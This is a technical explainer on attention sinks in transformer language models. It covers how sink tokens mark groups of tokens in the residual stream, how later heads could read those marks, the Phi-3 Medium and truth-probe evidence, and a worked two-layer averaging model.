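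A vector that every token receives marks no group, but it can still affect the model. For example, adding (3, 3) to two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) moves them to (4, 3) and (3, 4). The difference between them is unchanged, but both vectors are now five times as long. The next normalization divides by this length, which shrinks the difference to a fifth. A large shared vector can therefore make tokens harder to tell apart in the next layer without changing the centred variance in the residual stream.

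Yoo and colleagues found signs that a shared vector can also help. They turned the head outputs of ordinary tokens towards the sink's value without changing the outputs' length. Scores on three parts of AVHBench, a test of hallucination in video and audio, rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and the tokens then gave less attention to the sinks. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the tokens no longer had to attend to the sink to get the shared vector. The gains are small, but they suggest that the shared direction has some function.

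### How later sinks divide a text

In a language model, the causal mask partly determines the grouping. Suppose the start token and a full stop at position 40 are both sinks in some head. Tokens 2 to 39 can attend to the start token but not to the full stop. Tokens from position 40 on can attend to both. If their queries match the full stop's key better, they attend to the full stop, and the head divides the text at position 40. The full stop can attend to itself, so it can belong to the group it opens. Another sink at position 90 could divide the text again, leaving three stretches, each with a different vector.

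The mask guarantees only that no token joins the group of a sink that comes after it. It doesn't make token 41 prefer the full stop to the start token. That depends on the scores $S_{ij}$ that go into softmax, since the ratio of the two weights is

$$\frac{A_{it}}{A_{is}} = \exp(S_{it} - S_{is})$$

To get eight times the weight of the start token, the full stop needs a score higher by $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. If every new sink needed this margin over the previous one for all later tokens, the tenth sink would need a score about 19 higher than the first. Position encoding could avoid this escalation by lowering a sink's score with distance.

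If later tokens don't consistently prefer one sink, the groups need not be contiguous. Some tokens after the full stop could attend to it while others attend to the start token, depending on their queries. The head would still mark two groups, but they would be interleaved. Image models can have scattered groups simply because, without a causal mask, any patch can attend to any sink.

### An example with two sinks

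The invented text from earlier, "The rain. We left", has two sinks, the start token and the full stop. Keep the attention weights from that example and follow two coordinates of the residual stream. In these coordinates, the start token has the value (4, 0) and the full stop has the value (0, 4). The other values are short: (0, 1) for "The", (1, 0) for "rain", (−1, 0) for "We" and (0, −1) for "left". (Values also depend on the coordinates not shown here, so tokens with similar positions can have different values.)

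The output for "We" is

$$0.08\,(4, 0) + 0.84\,(0, 4) + (-0.03,\ 0.01) = (0.29,\ 3.37)$$

where the last term on the left is the contribution of the three ordinary tokens. The same calculation for all six tokens gives:

| Token | Weight on start | Weight on full stop | Before | Head output | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | – | (0.0, 1.0) | (4.00, 0.00) | (4.00, 1.00) |
| The | 0.90 | – | (1.0, 0.0) | (3.60, 0.10) | (4.60, 0.10) |
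| rain | 0.85 | – | (−1.0, −1.0) | (3.50, 0.05) | (2.50, −0.95) |
| full stop | 0.10 | 0.85 | (0.0, 0.5) | (0.42, 3.43) | (0.42, 3.93) |
| We | 0.08 | 0.84 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.29, 3.37) | (1.29, 3.87) |
| left | 0.06 | 0.82 | (−1.0, −0.5) | (0.23, 3.25) | (−0.77, 2.75) |

Before the update, a token's position gives almost no information about which half of the text it comes from. Each token's nearest neighbour is in the other half, at a distance of 0.5. Afterwards, tokens in the same half are at most 2.5 apart, and tokens in different halves are at least 3.9 apart. The difference between the two halves accounts for 0.6 percent of the centred variance before the update and 83 percent after it.

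Without the second sink, the last three tokens give the start token the weight they had given the full stop, and everything else stays the same.

| Token | Weight on start | Before | Head output | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | (0.0, 1.0) | (4.00, 0.00) | (4.00, 1.00) |
| The | 0.90 | (1.0, 0.0) | (3.60, 0.10) | (4.60, 0.10) |
| rain | 0.85 | (−1.0, −1.0) | (3.50, 0.05) | (2.50, −0.95) |
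| full stop | 0.95 | (0.0, 0.5) | (3.82, 0.03) | (3.82, 0.53) |
| We | 0.92 | (1.0, 0.5) | (3.65, 0.01) | (4.65, 0.51) |
| left | 0.88 | (−1.0, −0.5) | (3.51, −0.03) | (2.51, −0.53) |

All six tokens have moved about 3.5 to 4 units to the right. "The" is again next to "We", and "rain" is next to "left". The split between the halves accounts for 0.3 percent of the variance. The centred variance has risen only from 1.12 to 1.22, whereas with two sinks it rose to 7.08.

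The second table also applies to a head whose two sinks have the same value. If the full stop's value were (4, 0), "We" would get 0.08 + 0.84 = 0.92 times that vector from the two sinks together, the same as when the start token is the only sink. The attention weights would still show two clear sinks and divide the tokens into two groups, but the residual stream would contain no information about the grouping.

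This possibility is a concern because massive activations tend to give sinks nearly the same value. The cosine threshold of 0.95 that Wong and colleagues used to identify sinks still leaves some room for a difference, since two unit vectors with that cosine are 0.32 apart.

The two sinks don't both need large values. If the start token has a value of zero and the full stop keeps its value of (0, 4), "The" and "rain" hardly move, while the full stop, "We" and "left" each move up by more than three units. The first sink acts as a no-op and the second as a broadcast, and together they sort the text into unmarked and marked tokens. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the first token serves as a bias or an off switch while later sinks mark tokens.

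The stable rank is 1.75 for the head with two sinks of equal strength and 1.00 for the head with one sink. But it is also 1.00 when the start token's value is zero, even though that head separates the two halves clearly. A stable rank near one is therefore good evidence of a shared vector, but it doesn't show whether all tokens receive that vector or only some.

In very deep transformers, token vectors can lose dimensions and become increasingly alike, which is known as rank collapse. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Zhang, Khan and Papyan propose that sinks may cause this, because tokens cluster around the sink they attend to. In the example, though, the tokens within a group don't move towards each other. "The" and "rain" are 2.2 apart before the update and 2.3 after it. The groups stand out because they have moved further apart. Fesser and colleagues make a similar point for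 a single sink, where the update has low rank but the tokens don't collapse towards their mean. Normalization could still cause some clustering by shrinking the differences within each group, as with the vector (3, 3).

### Two sinks in Phi-3 Medium

Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of grouping in Phi-3 Medium, an open language model from Microsoft. The first evidence in the February version comes from head 6 of layer 3 on a single prompt. The head's attention map has two sinks, each attracting attention from later tokens.

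They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's outputs. They projected each output onto the top two or three directions, rescaled the results to between 0 and 255, and used them as amounts of red, green and blue, so tokens with similar outputs have similar colours. Tokens that attend to the first sink appeared in shades of red, and those that attend to the second in shades of green. A similar grouping appears in the residual stream at layer 17.

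A plot of the raw outputs also shows an outlier feature at the sink, which the attention weights copy to the tokens attending to it. The February version therefore describes the tag as an outlier feature, while the September 2025 revision, *Attention Sinks*, describes it as a common direction in embedding space. The second description is more general because a value vector can point in any direction. An outlier feature is the special case in which the vector lies almost entirely along one coordinate. Two sinks that write to the same coordinate can still mark different groups if the numbers they write differ in size or sign.

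The appendix repeats the analysis with other prompts, some containing worked reasoning and some ending with an instruction to think step by step. It also adds head 30 of layer 3 and heads 14 and 16 of layer 5. For one prompt, Zhang and colleagues report that the input to layer 3 showed no meaningful clustering. This is evidence that the groups did not exist before the head acted, but it is incomplete because a plot of the top two or three components would miss groups that differ along a direction of small variance. The tokens may well differ along such a direction if their queries select different sinks.

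The colours add little to the attention map beyond showing that the two sinks have different values in these heads. If most tokens give nearly all their attention to one of the two sinks, their outputs must lie close to $v_s$ or $v_t$. They therefore form two clusters whenever the rest of the output is small compared with the difference between $v_s$ and $v_t$. The rescaling hides the size of that difference because it stretches any variation over the full range of colours, so slightly different values could produce the same red and green picture as very different ones.

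Position could also explain the pattern of colours. When later tokens attend to the latest sink, each group is a continuous stretch of text, so anything else that changes along the text, such as its topic, could produce a similar pattern further on in the residual stream, where the outputs of many heads are mixed. Interleaved groups would be stronger evidence that the sinks cause the pattern, because tokens from the same passage would have different colours depending on which sink they attend to.

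The February version does not report how many heads group tokens this way, and it gives no numerical measure of how distinct the groups are. Readers have to judge the clusters by eye, in heads selected for the paper. The share of variance between groups, as in the example above, would be one way to measure how distinct the groups are in each head.

Changing a sink's value would be a more direct test. If the attention weights stay fixed and a different value $\tilde v_s$ replaces $v_s$, the output for each token changes by

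$$\Delta o_i = A_{is}\,(\tilde v_s - v_s)$$

Tokens that attend to this sink should all move by nearly the same vector, while those that attend to the other should hardly move. Fesser and colleagues use this kind of replacement in synthetic tasks and image models. The February version reports only the observed colours for the two sinks in Phi-3 Medium.

### More heads in reasoning models

According to the September revision, the findings extend to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps. The mechanism spans more heads in these models and explains more of the variance in the token vectors. The abstract of *Attention Sinks* gives no figures for either comparison.

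The two results could be connected, because the outputs of all heads in a layer add up in the residual stream. If several heads have a sink at the same token $s$, the total mark on token $i$ is

$$m_i = \sum_h A^{(h)}_{is}\,v^{(h)}_s$$

where $h$ runs over those heads. Each head has its own value matrix, so the vectors in this sum generally differ. Suppose that ten heads each contribute a vector of length one. The total has length 10 if the vectors all point the same way and about 3.2 if they are perpendicular. In both cases the mark is longer than that of a single head, so it would account for more of the variance, provided that other tokens don't receive the same sum.

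Different heads can divide the text in different places. If one head splits it at a full stop and another at a line break, each token carries one mark from each head. When the sinks' values point in different directions, later layers could in principle read the two splits separately. More heads could therefore strengthen one grouping or add new ones, and either would be consistent with the finding that more heads explain more variance.

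Reasoning models might also have more sinks, though Wong and colleagues' counts of secondary sinks don't show whether they do. A long written solution contains many tokens that could become sinks, so a fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same text. Otherwise, the greater variance could come from the longer and more regular text that reasoning models write.

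## How later layers can read the marks

A mark in the residual stream affects the model's output only if some later component responds to it. An attention head could respond when it computes attention scores or copies vectors between tokens, and a feed-forward network could respond directly. All of these routes are mathematically possible, but there is much less evidence that trained models use them.

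### Comparing tags in a later head

Let $m_i$ be the mark, or tag, that token $i$ received by attending to a sink, and let $c_i$ be everything else in its residual vector, so that $x_i = c_i + m_i$. Leaving normalization aside for now, a later head computes the score

$$S_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt d}$$

Substituting content plus tag for both tokens gives four terms:

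$$S_{ij} = \underbrace{c_i^\top M c_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{c_i^\top M m_j}_{\text{content–tag}} + \underbrace{m_i^\top M c_j}_{\text{tag–content}} + \underbrace{m_i^\top M m_j}_{\text{tag–tag}}$$

The content–content term is the score the head would compute without any tags. The content–tag term can make a token outside a group attend to the whole group. For example, a question at the end of a prompt could attend to everything that follows a certain full stop. The tag–content term adds the same vector to the query of every token in a group, which shifts their attention towards the same kind of content. The tag–tag term depends on how well the two tags match, so it can raise attention within a group.

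Suppose that one group has the tag $a$ and a later group has the tag $b$. The tag–tag term favours the later group's own tokens if

$$b^\top M b > b^\top M a$$

If the groups are continuous stretches of text, this condition is enough in a causal model, because tokens in the earlier group can't attend to the later group. Interleaved groups also need $a^\top M a > a^\top M b$. Adding the two conditions gives $(a-b)^\top M (a-b) > 0$, which is impossible if the tags are equal.

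Softmax turns a difference in scores into a ratio of attention weights, so an advantage of 3 multiplies relative attention by $e^3$, about 20. Suppose a token can attend to 100 others, 10 of them in its group. If all the scores are equal, the group gets 10 percent of the attention. If the tag–tag term adds 3 to the scores within the group, its share rises to 69 percent.

The two-sink example from the previous section illustrates all four terms. Suppose a later head multiplies the dot product of the two coordinates by 0.3. We can then compare the score "left" gives to "We", which is in the same half of the text, with the score it gives to "The", which is in the other half.

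| Term | Score for "We" | Score for "The" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content–content | −0.38 | −0.32 | −0.06 |
| Content–tag | −0.63 | −1.09 | 0.46 |
| Tag–content | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Tag–tag | 3.33 | 0.26 | 3.07 |
| **Total** | **2.89** | **−0.98** | **3.87** |

Without tags, "left" would attend almost equally to "We" and "The", but the tags make it attend to "We" about 48 times as much as to "The". Most of this difference comes from the tag–tag term.

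Doubling the length of every tag doubles the two mixed terms and quadruples the tag–tag term. Zhang and colleagues rely on this in a hand-built two-layer model, where the tag–tag term eventually outweighs the others as the tags get longer.

Matching tags can also work when the tags vary between prompts. A later full stop can have a different value in every prompt, while the matrix $M$ is fixed after training. A head that compares two tags only has to preserve the directions in which tags tend to differ, whereas a head that uses the content–tag term has to respond to a particular tag, which must therefore be similar across prompts. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, $M$ also depends on the distance between the tokens, so a match that works at 10 tokens may fail at 1,000.

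### Feed-forward networks and copying heads

A neuron in a feed-forward network with input weights $w$ receives

$$w \cdot x_i = w \cdot c_i + w \cdot m_i$$

If ordinary tokens produce inputs between −3 and −1 and the tag adds 3, the neuron is active only for tagged tokens and can write a new vector into just those tokens. Networks that multiply two projections can also combine the tag with content, because one projection can respond to the tag and the other to a word's meaning. Like the content–tag route, this needs a tag with a fairly stable direction, because $w$ is fixed.

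A later head can also copy a tag to tokens that never attended to the sink. If $W$ stands for the head's value and output matrices combined, its output is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}W c_j + \sum_j A_{ij}W m_j$$

When a head spreads its attention over many tokens of one group, their differing contents partly cancel, but their shared tag does not. If 16 tokens have contents of length one that point in random directions, the average content has a length of about 0.25, while the average tag is as long as each individual tag. The receiving token gets a blurred version of the group's content and a clear version of the group's tag, if $W$ doesn't remove the tag.

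### What can weaken a tag

Each layer normalizes the residual vector before reading it, so a tag's effect depends on its length relative to the whole vector. Suppose a tag has length 4 in vectors of length 10, and later layers add enough to make the vectors 40 long. The tag is still there, but normalization now shrinks it four times as much. The tag–tag term contains two tags, so it falls by a factor of 16. An attention score advantage of 3 becomes 0.19, which raises relative attention by a factor of only 1.2 instead of 20. A later head can compensate with larger weights along the tag's direction, but training has to produce those weights.

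Normalization has an even stronger effect on the sink itself. If the sink has a massive activation, normalization makes almost everything else in its vector negligible, including any tag. A head that matches tags might therefore group the tokens that attended to a full stop but leave out the full stop itself.

Later layers can also cancel a tag by adding an opposing vector, or make tagged and untagged tokens harder to separate by adding unrelated information along the same direction. Attending to the same sink again can strengthen the tag.

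### From layer 3 to layer 17 in Phi-3 Medium

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues present evidence that tags survive into later layers. After finding two groups of tokens in the output of head 6 in layer 3, they recorded the input to the feed-forward network in layer 17 for the same prompt and coloured the tokens by their main directions of variation, as before. Tokens that had attended to the first sink appeared green, and those that had attended to the second appeared brown and yellow. Plots for other prompts show similar groups at layers 18, 21 and 38.

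The paper takes the layer 17 result as evidence that "the model has utilized the tags generated in the earlier layer". The result doesn't establish this, because a tag written in layer 3 stays in the residual stream even if no later layer uses it. The measurement was also taken at the input to a feed-forward network, so it shows what the network receives but not how it responds.

The groups are still visible at layer 17, even though a plot of the top two or three components shows only large differences and every layer after layer 3 adds to the residual stream. Either the original tag was large or later layers strengthened the difference. But a later head could strengthen it by attending to the same two sinks again, without responding to the earlier tags. Each plot also has its own directions of variation, so a red group in one and a green group in the other may or may not share the same vector.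 The plots show that the division into groups persists, but they don't show that a particular tag does.

Two of the appendix prompts, which end with "Let's think step by step", may show copying. In later layers a sink forms on that phrase, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the head's output there reflects the earlier tags. If the phrase collects tags and passes them on, that would be an example of the copying route. The only evidence is again coloured plots.

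### How to test whether a model uses a tag

A direct test would change the tags and leave the content alone. For some tokens in one group, replace the tag $m_i$ with the other group's tag $\tilde m_i$:

$$x_i' = x_i - m_i + \tilde m_i$$

If nothing else changes, the score that a later token $k$ gives to token $i$ changes by

$$x_k^\top M(\tilde m_i - m_i)$$

Later heads that use the tags should now treat the altered tokens as members of the other group. This will affect the output only if the prompt includes a question whose answer depends on the grouping, such as a question about the second of two lists. If moving the second list's tag onto a word in the first list makes the model include that word in its answer, the model uses the tag.

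Removing a tag is simpler than swapping it, but the result is harder to interpret because removal also changes the vector's length and therefore the next normalization. Swapping tags of equal length mostly avoids this. A random vector of the same length, or a tag from another token in the same group, could serve as a control. Researchers would also need to swap the tags from several heads at once, since other heads attending to the same sinks might otherwise restore the original grouping.

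Gao and Gao (2026) ran a test of this kind in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, though not on sinks. They gave three models, each with three to four billion parameters, a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after bad ones, followed by a new sentence to label. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. About ninety later heads then compare the new sentence's class with the keys of the labels and copy the matching labels.

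Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the other label by 2.87 on prompts with six examples. Leaving the sentence unchanged and swapping in only the altered keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 of that drop. Substituting a different sentence of the same class changed the result by only 0.08. The later heads therefore respond to the class stored at the label tokens, which they read through the keys. In a trained model, one set of heads can evidently write a mark that another set reads.

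In the study, disabling six of the heads that Gao and Gao had identified as writers had no more effect than disabling six random heads from the same layers, because the work is spread over so many heads. Removing one head's sink tag from Phi-3 Medium might likewise have little effect even if the tags matter collectively, so a negative result could be misleading.

Fesser and colleagues intervened on sinks in pretrained image models. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero substantially changed the final-layer vectors, while replacing it with the value of a sink from another image changed them much less. The shared vector therefore contributes to the final vectors, but these results don't show whether later layers respond to it. Removing it would change the final vectors even if no later layer responded, because the residual stream would lack one of its terms. Measuring how the intervention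 changes later attention weights would be more informative.

Zhang and colleagues' pruning experiments intervene too, but they alter weights throughout the model, so they can't isolate the reading of tags.

### What the truth probes can show

The September 2025 revision, *Attention Sinks*, reports that tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. Zhang, Khan and Papyan found this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the text. A linear probe computes

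$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If the probe classifies new statements correctly, the vectors contain information that correlates with truth. The language model itself doesn't change during this process, and it may never use the direction $\theta$.

A tag is a multiple of the sink's value, so a probe can use it to tell whether a statement is true only if that value depends on the statement. This rules out the first token as the sink, since its value doesn't depend on the statement. The probing result therefore supports the view that some later sinks pass on information about the text, and counts against the idea that every sink is a no-op or a constant bias.

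The shared vector also means that each statement provides only one independent example, however many tokens carry its tag. A sound test has to keep all of a statement's tokens together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognizing the statement.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ordinary probing, which tests whether a hidden vector correlates with a property, from causal probing, which changes the vector and measures the effect on the next token. If a vector encodes whether a subject is singular or plural, for example, changing that property should switch the model's prediction between "is" and "are".

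A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model relies on the direction the probe found. In *The Geometry of Truth*, an earlier study of LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained several kinds of probe on statements about cities and their negations. They then shifted the model's vectors along each probe's direction to make it treat false statements about Spanish words as true, and the reverse. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is with a genuine statement of the other kind. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction between the average true and average false statement scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, even though both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

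*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* predicts false outputs from the amount of attention that sinks receive. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, even though its only inputs were attention weights. This fits the idea that sinks with large values do something different from no-ops. But the result has a similar limit, because a correlation doesn't show that the sinks' values cause or prevent false outputs.

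### How a full stop could collect information

A tag can encode whether a statement is true only if the sink has first collected that information. A full stop is a good place to collect it in a causal model because it can attend to the whole sentence before it. Early heads could move information from the words to the full stop, and feed-forward networks could combine it. A later head could then pass the result to the tokens that attend to the full stop.

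Older evidence supports the collecting step. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 prompts such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced individual residual vectors with those from the same prompt about Toronto, where the statement is true. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced vectors at the city's name, the end of the prompt, the statement's last word or its full stop. The shifts along probe directions described above were also at the last word and full stop, so the model does use what it stores there. Marks and Tegmark also cite a 2023 study of sentiment by Tigges and colleagues that noted the same kind of summary at punctuation.

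Later tests support this only in part. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) changed the last token of a prompt from a colon to a full stop and found nearly the same truth direction, especially in later layers. So the direction doesn't depend on the full stop in particular, and the token's position at the end of the text may matter more.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much information a full stop's vector contains. For seven language models, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text word for word from that vector alone. It reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", at all five depths tested. Accuracy was typically above 85 percent for lists of three to five nouns and above 50 percent for more complex sentences. But they point out that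 the separate network extracted the text, not the language model, so this experiment doesn't show that the language model uses the information.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the vectors at punctuation tokens. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic questions about short texts, then set some tokens' vectors to zero in one layer at a time. They called punctuation necessary if accuracy collapsed without the full stops and question mark, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high with only those tokens left. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of the DeepSeek model's 24 and none of Gemma's.

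Even the GPT-2 result is limited evidence that full stops hold information about their sentences. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. The prompts end with the question, so by then the question mark may just hold the answer the model is about to give. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. Setting a full stop to zero also removes any sink at that position, so accuracy could fall because attention patterns change, even if the full stop held no information about its sentence.

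Swapping vectors between prompts is a cleaner test. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the first full stop's vector with one from a different text, the DeepSeek model gave the answer that fitted the new text in about 60 percent of cases at layer 4, compared with about 20 percent at the layers before and after. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap hardly changed Gemma's answers. So some models move information about a sentence through its full stop in a narrow range of layers, while others apparently don't depend on it.

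None of these experiments shows that the full stops were sinks. A single answering token can read a sentence's truth from a full stop even if few other tokens attend to it. Marks and Tegmark ran many of their tests on LLaMA-2-13B, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the start token, so the full stops that stored truth there were probably not sinks with massive activations.

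Being a strong sink also conflicts with collecting information. Punctuation that attends mostly to itself takes in little from its sentence, and a massive activation then leaves only a trace of that information after normalization. A probe can still detect the trace, particularly if researchers first rescale each coordinate, as McCoy and colleagues did before training their reconstruction network, but the model's own heads read it without that rescaling.

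A token that becomes a sink in the middle layers has had more layers in which to collect information, but the feed-forward network that makes it a sink also turns its vector towards the first token's. A truth tag can matter only if enough information about the sentence remains after this step to change the sink's value vector noticeably. Comparing the sink's unnormalized value vectors in the same head after true and false statements would show whether enough remains.

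## A task solved by marking: averaging the numbers after a separator

In trained models, it is hard to confirm that later layers read the marks that sinks leave. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a model small enough to check by hand, with two attention layers and two coordinates per token. The model averages the numbers that come after a separator token in a list. The separator captures the attention of the tokens after it and marks them with its value. The marks stay in the residual stream, where the second layer uses them to select the numbers to average. Zhang and colleagues call this process "catch, tag, release", after the way marine biologists tag fish.

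### The task and the model

The input is a list of $T$ tokens, all of them numbers except for one separator at position $t$:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1},\ \text{separator},\ x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T)$$

The model must output the mean of the numbers after the separator. The separator's position varies from list to list.

Each token starts with a vector of two coordinates, the first for a number and the second for a tag:

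$$e_i = (x_i,\ -1) \ \text{ for a number}, \qquad e_t = (s_{\text{num}},\ -s_{\text{tag}}) \ \text{ for the separator}$$

The first layer has no learned query or key matrices, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, giving each token a new vector $h_i$. The second layer computes an output only for the last token, and that output is the model's answer. Both layers use a causal mask. The model has no feed-forward networks, normalization or position encoding.

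The paper's theorem sets $s_{\text{num}} = 0$ and chooses these matrices:

$$W_V^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = W_Q^2 W_K^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b \\ 0 & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first value matrix drops the number and reverses the sign of the tag coordinate. $M$ determines the scores in the second layer. The second value matrix returns the number and drops the tag. The constant $d$ can be any positive number (not the vector length from earlier formulas), and $b$ can be any number. By the theorem, the model's output with these choices approaches the correct mean for any list as $s_{\text{tag}}$ goes to infinity.

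### The first layer marks the later numbers

A number after the separator has a score of $s_{\text{tag}}$ with the separator, because the two negative tag coordinates multiply to a positive number. Its score with another number $x_k$ is $1 + x_i x_k$. The separator's share of its attention is therefore

$$A_{it} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{tag}}}}{e^{s_{\text{tag}}} + \sum_{k \le i,\, k \ne t} e^{1 + x_i x_k}}$$

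As $s_{\text{tag}}$ grows, this share approaches one, and the weights on all the other tokens shrink in proportion to $e^{-s_{\text{tag}}}$. One denominator in the printed proof omits the wrong term, but the limit is the same. Numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so all their attention goes to numbers that also come before it.

After the first value matrix, every number has the value $(0, 1)$ and the separator has the value $(0, s_{\text{tag}})$. Zhang and colleagues work with limits from this point on, but the tag coordinate $\tau_i$ of each token after the first layer also has an exact form:

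$$\tau_i = \begin{cases} 0 & i < t \\ -(1 - A_{tt})(s_{\text{tag}} - 1) & i = t \\ A_{it}\,(s_{\text{tag}} - 1) & i > t \end{cases}$$

A number before the separator starts with a tag coordinate of −1. It receives an average of values that all equal 1, which brings the coordinate to exactly zero. A number after the separator receives almost $s_{\text{tag}}$ and ends up with a large positive tag.

The separator starts at $-s_{\text{tag}}$. Its score with itself is $s_{\text{tag}}^2$, so it attends almost entirely to itself and receives about $+s_{\text{tag}}$, which cancels its starting value. The separator's number coordinate is zero, so if it had the same tag as the later numbers, the model would average it in as an extra zero.

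The first layer never changes the number coordinate, so each token still has its original number.

### The second layer reads the marks

With the theorem's matrix $M$, the last token's score for token $j$ is

$$S_{Tj} = h_T^\top M h_j = (b\,x_T + d\,\tau_T)\,\tau_j$$

The $d$ part is the tag–tag term and the $b$ part is the content–tag term. As the tags get longer, the tag–tag term outgrows the content–tag term, so $b$ stops mattering in the limit.

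The proof compares each score with the last token's score for itself, which is roughly $d\,s_{\text{tag}}^2$. Numbers before the separator have a score of exactly zero, and the separator's score approaches zero. The last token's score therefore exceeds both by an amount that grows without bound, so their attention weights go to zero.

For the numbers after the separator, the proof must show that the scores become equal. The difference between two of them is about

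$$d\,s_{\text{tag}}^2\,(A_{jt} - A_{Tt})$$

The first factor grows without limit, but the difference in attention shrinks like $e^{-s_{\text{tag}}}$, which is faster than any square can grow. Their product therefore goes to zero, and each of the $T - t$ later numbers gets weight $1/(T-t)$. The second value matrix then returns the weighted sum of the number coordinates, which is the required mean, so the theorem is correct.

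### A worked example

One example is the list (0.4, −0.2, separator, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5), with $s_{\text{tag}} = 10$, $d = 1$ and $b = 0$. The correct answer is 0.3.

In the first layer, the last token has a score of 10 with the separator and scores between 0.9 and 1.25 with the five numbers, including itself. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026 and the other five exponentials add up to 15.3, the separator gets

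$$A_{63} = \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026 + 15.3} \approx 0.9993$$

of its attention. The last token's tag coordinate becomes $0.9993 \times 9 \approx 8.994$. The same calculation for every token gives:

| Token | Starting vector | Weight on separator | After first layer | Weight in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, −1) | – | (0.4, 0) | 0.0000 |
| −0.2 | (−0.2, −1) | – | (−0.2, 0) | 0.0000 |
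| separator | (0, −10) | 1.0000 | (0, 0.000) | 0.0000 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, −1) | 0.9996 | (0.1, 8.997) | 0.3375 |
| 0.3 | (0.3, −1) | 0.9995 | (0.3, 8.995) | 0.3336 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −1) | 0.9993 | (0.5, 8.994) | 0.3289 |

In the second layer, the last token's scores are about 80.9 for the three tagged numbers and zero for everything else. Each untagged token therefore gets a weight below $10^{-35}$. The output is

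$$0.3375 \times 0.1 + 0.3336 \times 0.3 + 0.3289 \times 0.5 \approx 0.298$$

The small error comes from the uneven weights. A later token has more numbers to attend to, so it gives the separator slightly less attention and gets a slightly smaller tag. The second layer then gives slightly more weight to the earliest numbers after the separator.

In this example, we can also test directly whether the model uses the tags, a test that is missing for Phi-3 Medium. Changing the tags shows that they alone determine which numbers the model averages. If we set the tag coordinate of the number 0.1 to zero after the first layer, the output changes to 0.40, the mean of 0.3 and 0.5. If we give the 0.4 at the start of the list a tag of 9, the output is 0.32, close to the mean of all four tagged numbers.

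### Where a finite tag fails

The theorem covers any list of numbers, but only in the limit. For every finite $s_{\text{tag}}$, some lists break the mechanism.

Capture fails when $1 + x_i x_k$ exceeds $s_{\text{tag}}$, because token $i$ then attends more to the number $x_k$ than to the separator. With $s_{\text{tag}} = 10$, any number larger than 3 attends more to itself than to the separator. If the three later numbers in the example are 1, 3 and 5 instead of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the last token has a score of 26 with itself and 10 with the separator. It gives the separator about one ten-millionth of its attention and gets practically no tag. Its scores in the second layer are then all close to zero, so it averages all six tokens and outputs 1.53 instead of 3.

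A larger $s_{\text{tag}}$ fixes this list, but a list with larger numbers still fails. A better solution is to make the first layer's scores depend only on the tag coordinates. Every number then has a score of exactly 1 with every other number, whatever their sizes, and the output for 1, 3 and 5 is 2.99. So the failure comes from using plain dot products in the first layer, and a model that could learn its own query and key matrices could avoid it.

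The theorem also doesn't show that sinks need low-rank attention matrices. Zhang and colleagues argue that low-rank structure in these matrices causes sinks, and they list the theorem's matrices as low rank. But the sink forms in the first layer, which uses plain dot products. This is equivalent to fixing the query–key matrix as the identity, which has full rank. The separator becomes a sink here because its starting vector is long. A low-rank matrix would make the sink more reliable, as in the modified version above.

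Long lists are a separate problem. For numbers close to zero, two tokens after the separator that are $n$ positions apart differ in their second-layer scores by about

$$d\,n\,(s_{\text{tag}} - 1)^2\, e^{1 - s_{\text{tag}}}$$

as long as nearly all their attention goes to the separator. With $s_{\text{tag}} = 10$ and $d = 1$, that is 0.01 per position, which is harmless in a list of six tokens. In a list with 1,000 numbers after the separator, however, the last token competes with so many others that its weight on the separator falls to 0.89. Its second-layer score for the first of those numbers is then 7.9 higher than its score for itself, which makes the first number's weight about 2,700 times as large. The separator is still a very strong sink by any usual measure, but the model no longer computes an average. Increasing $s_{\text{tag}}$ to 20 reduces the difference in scores to about 0.002.

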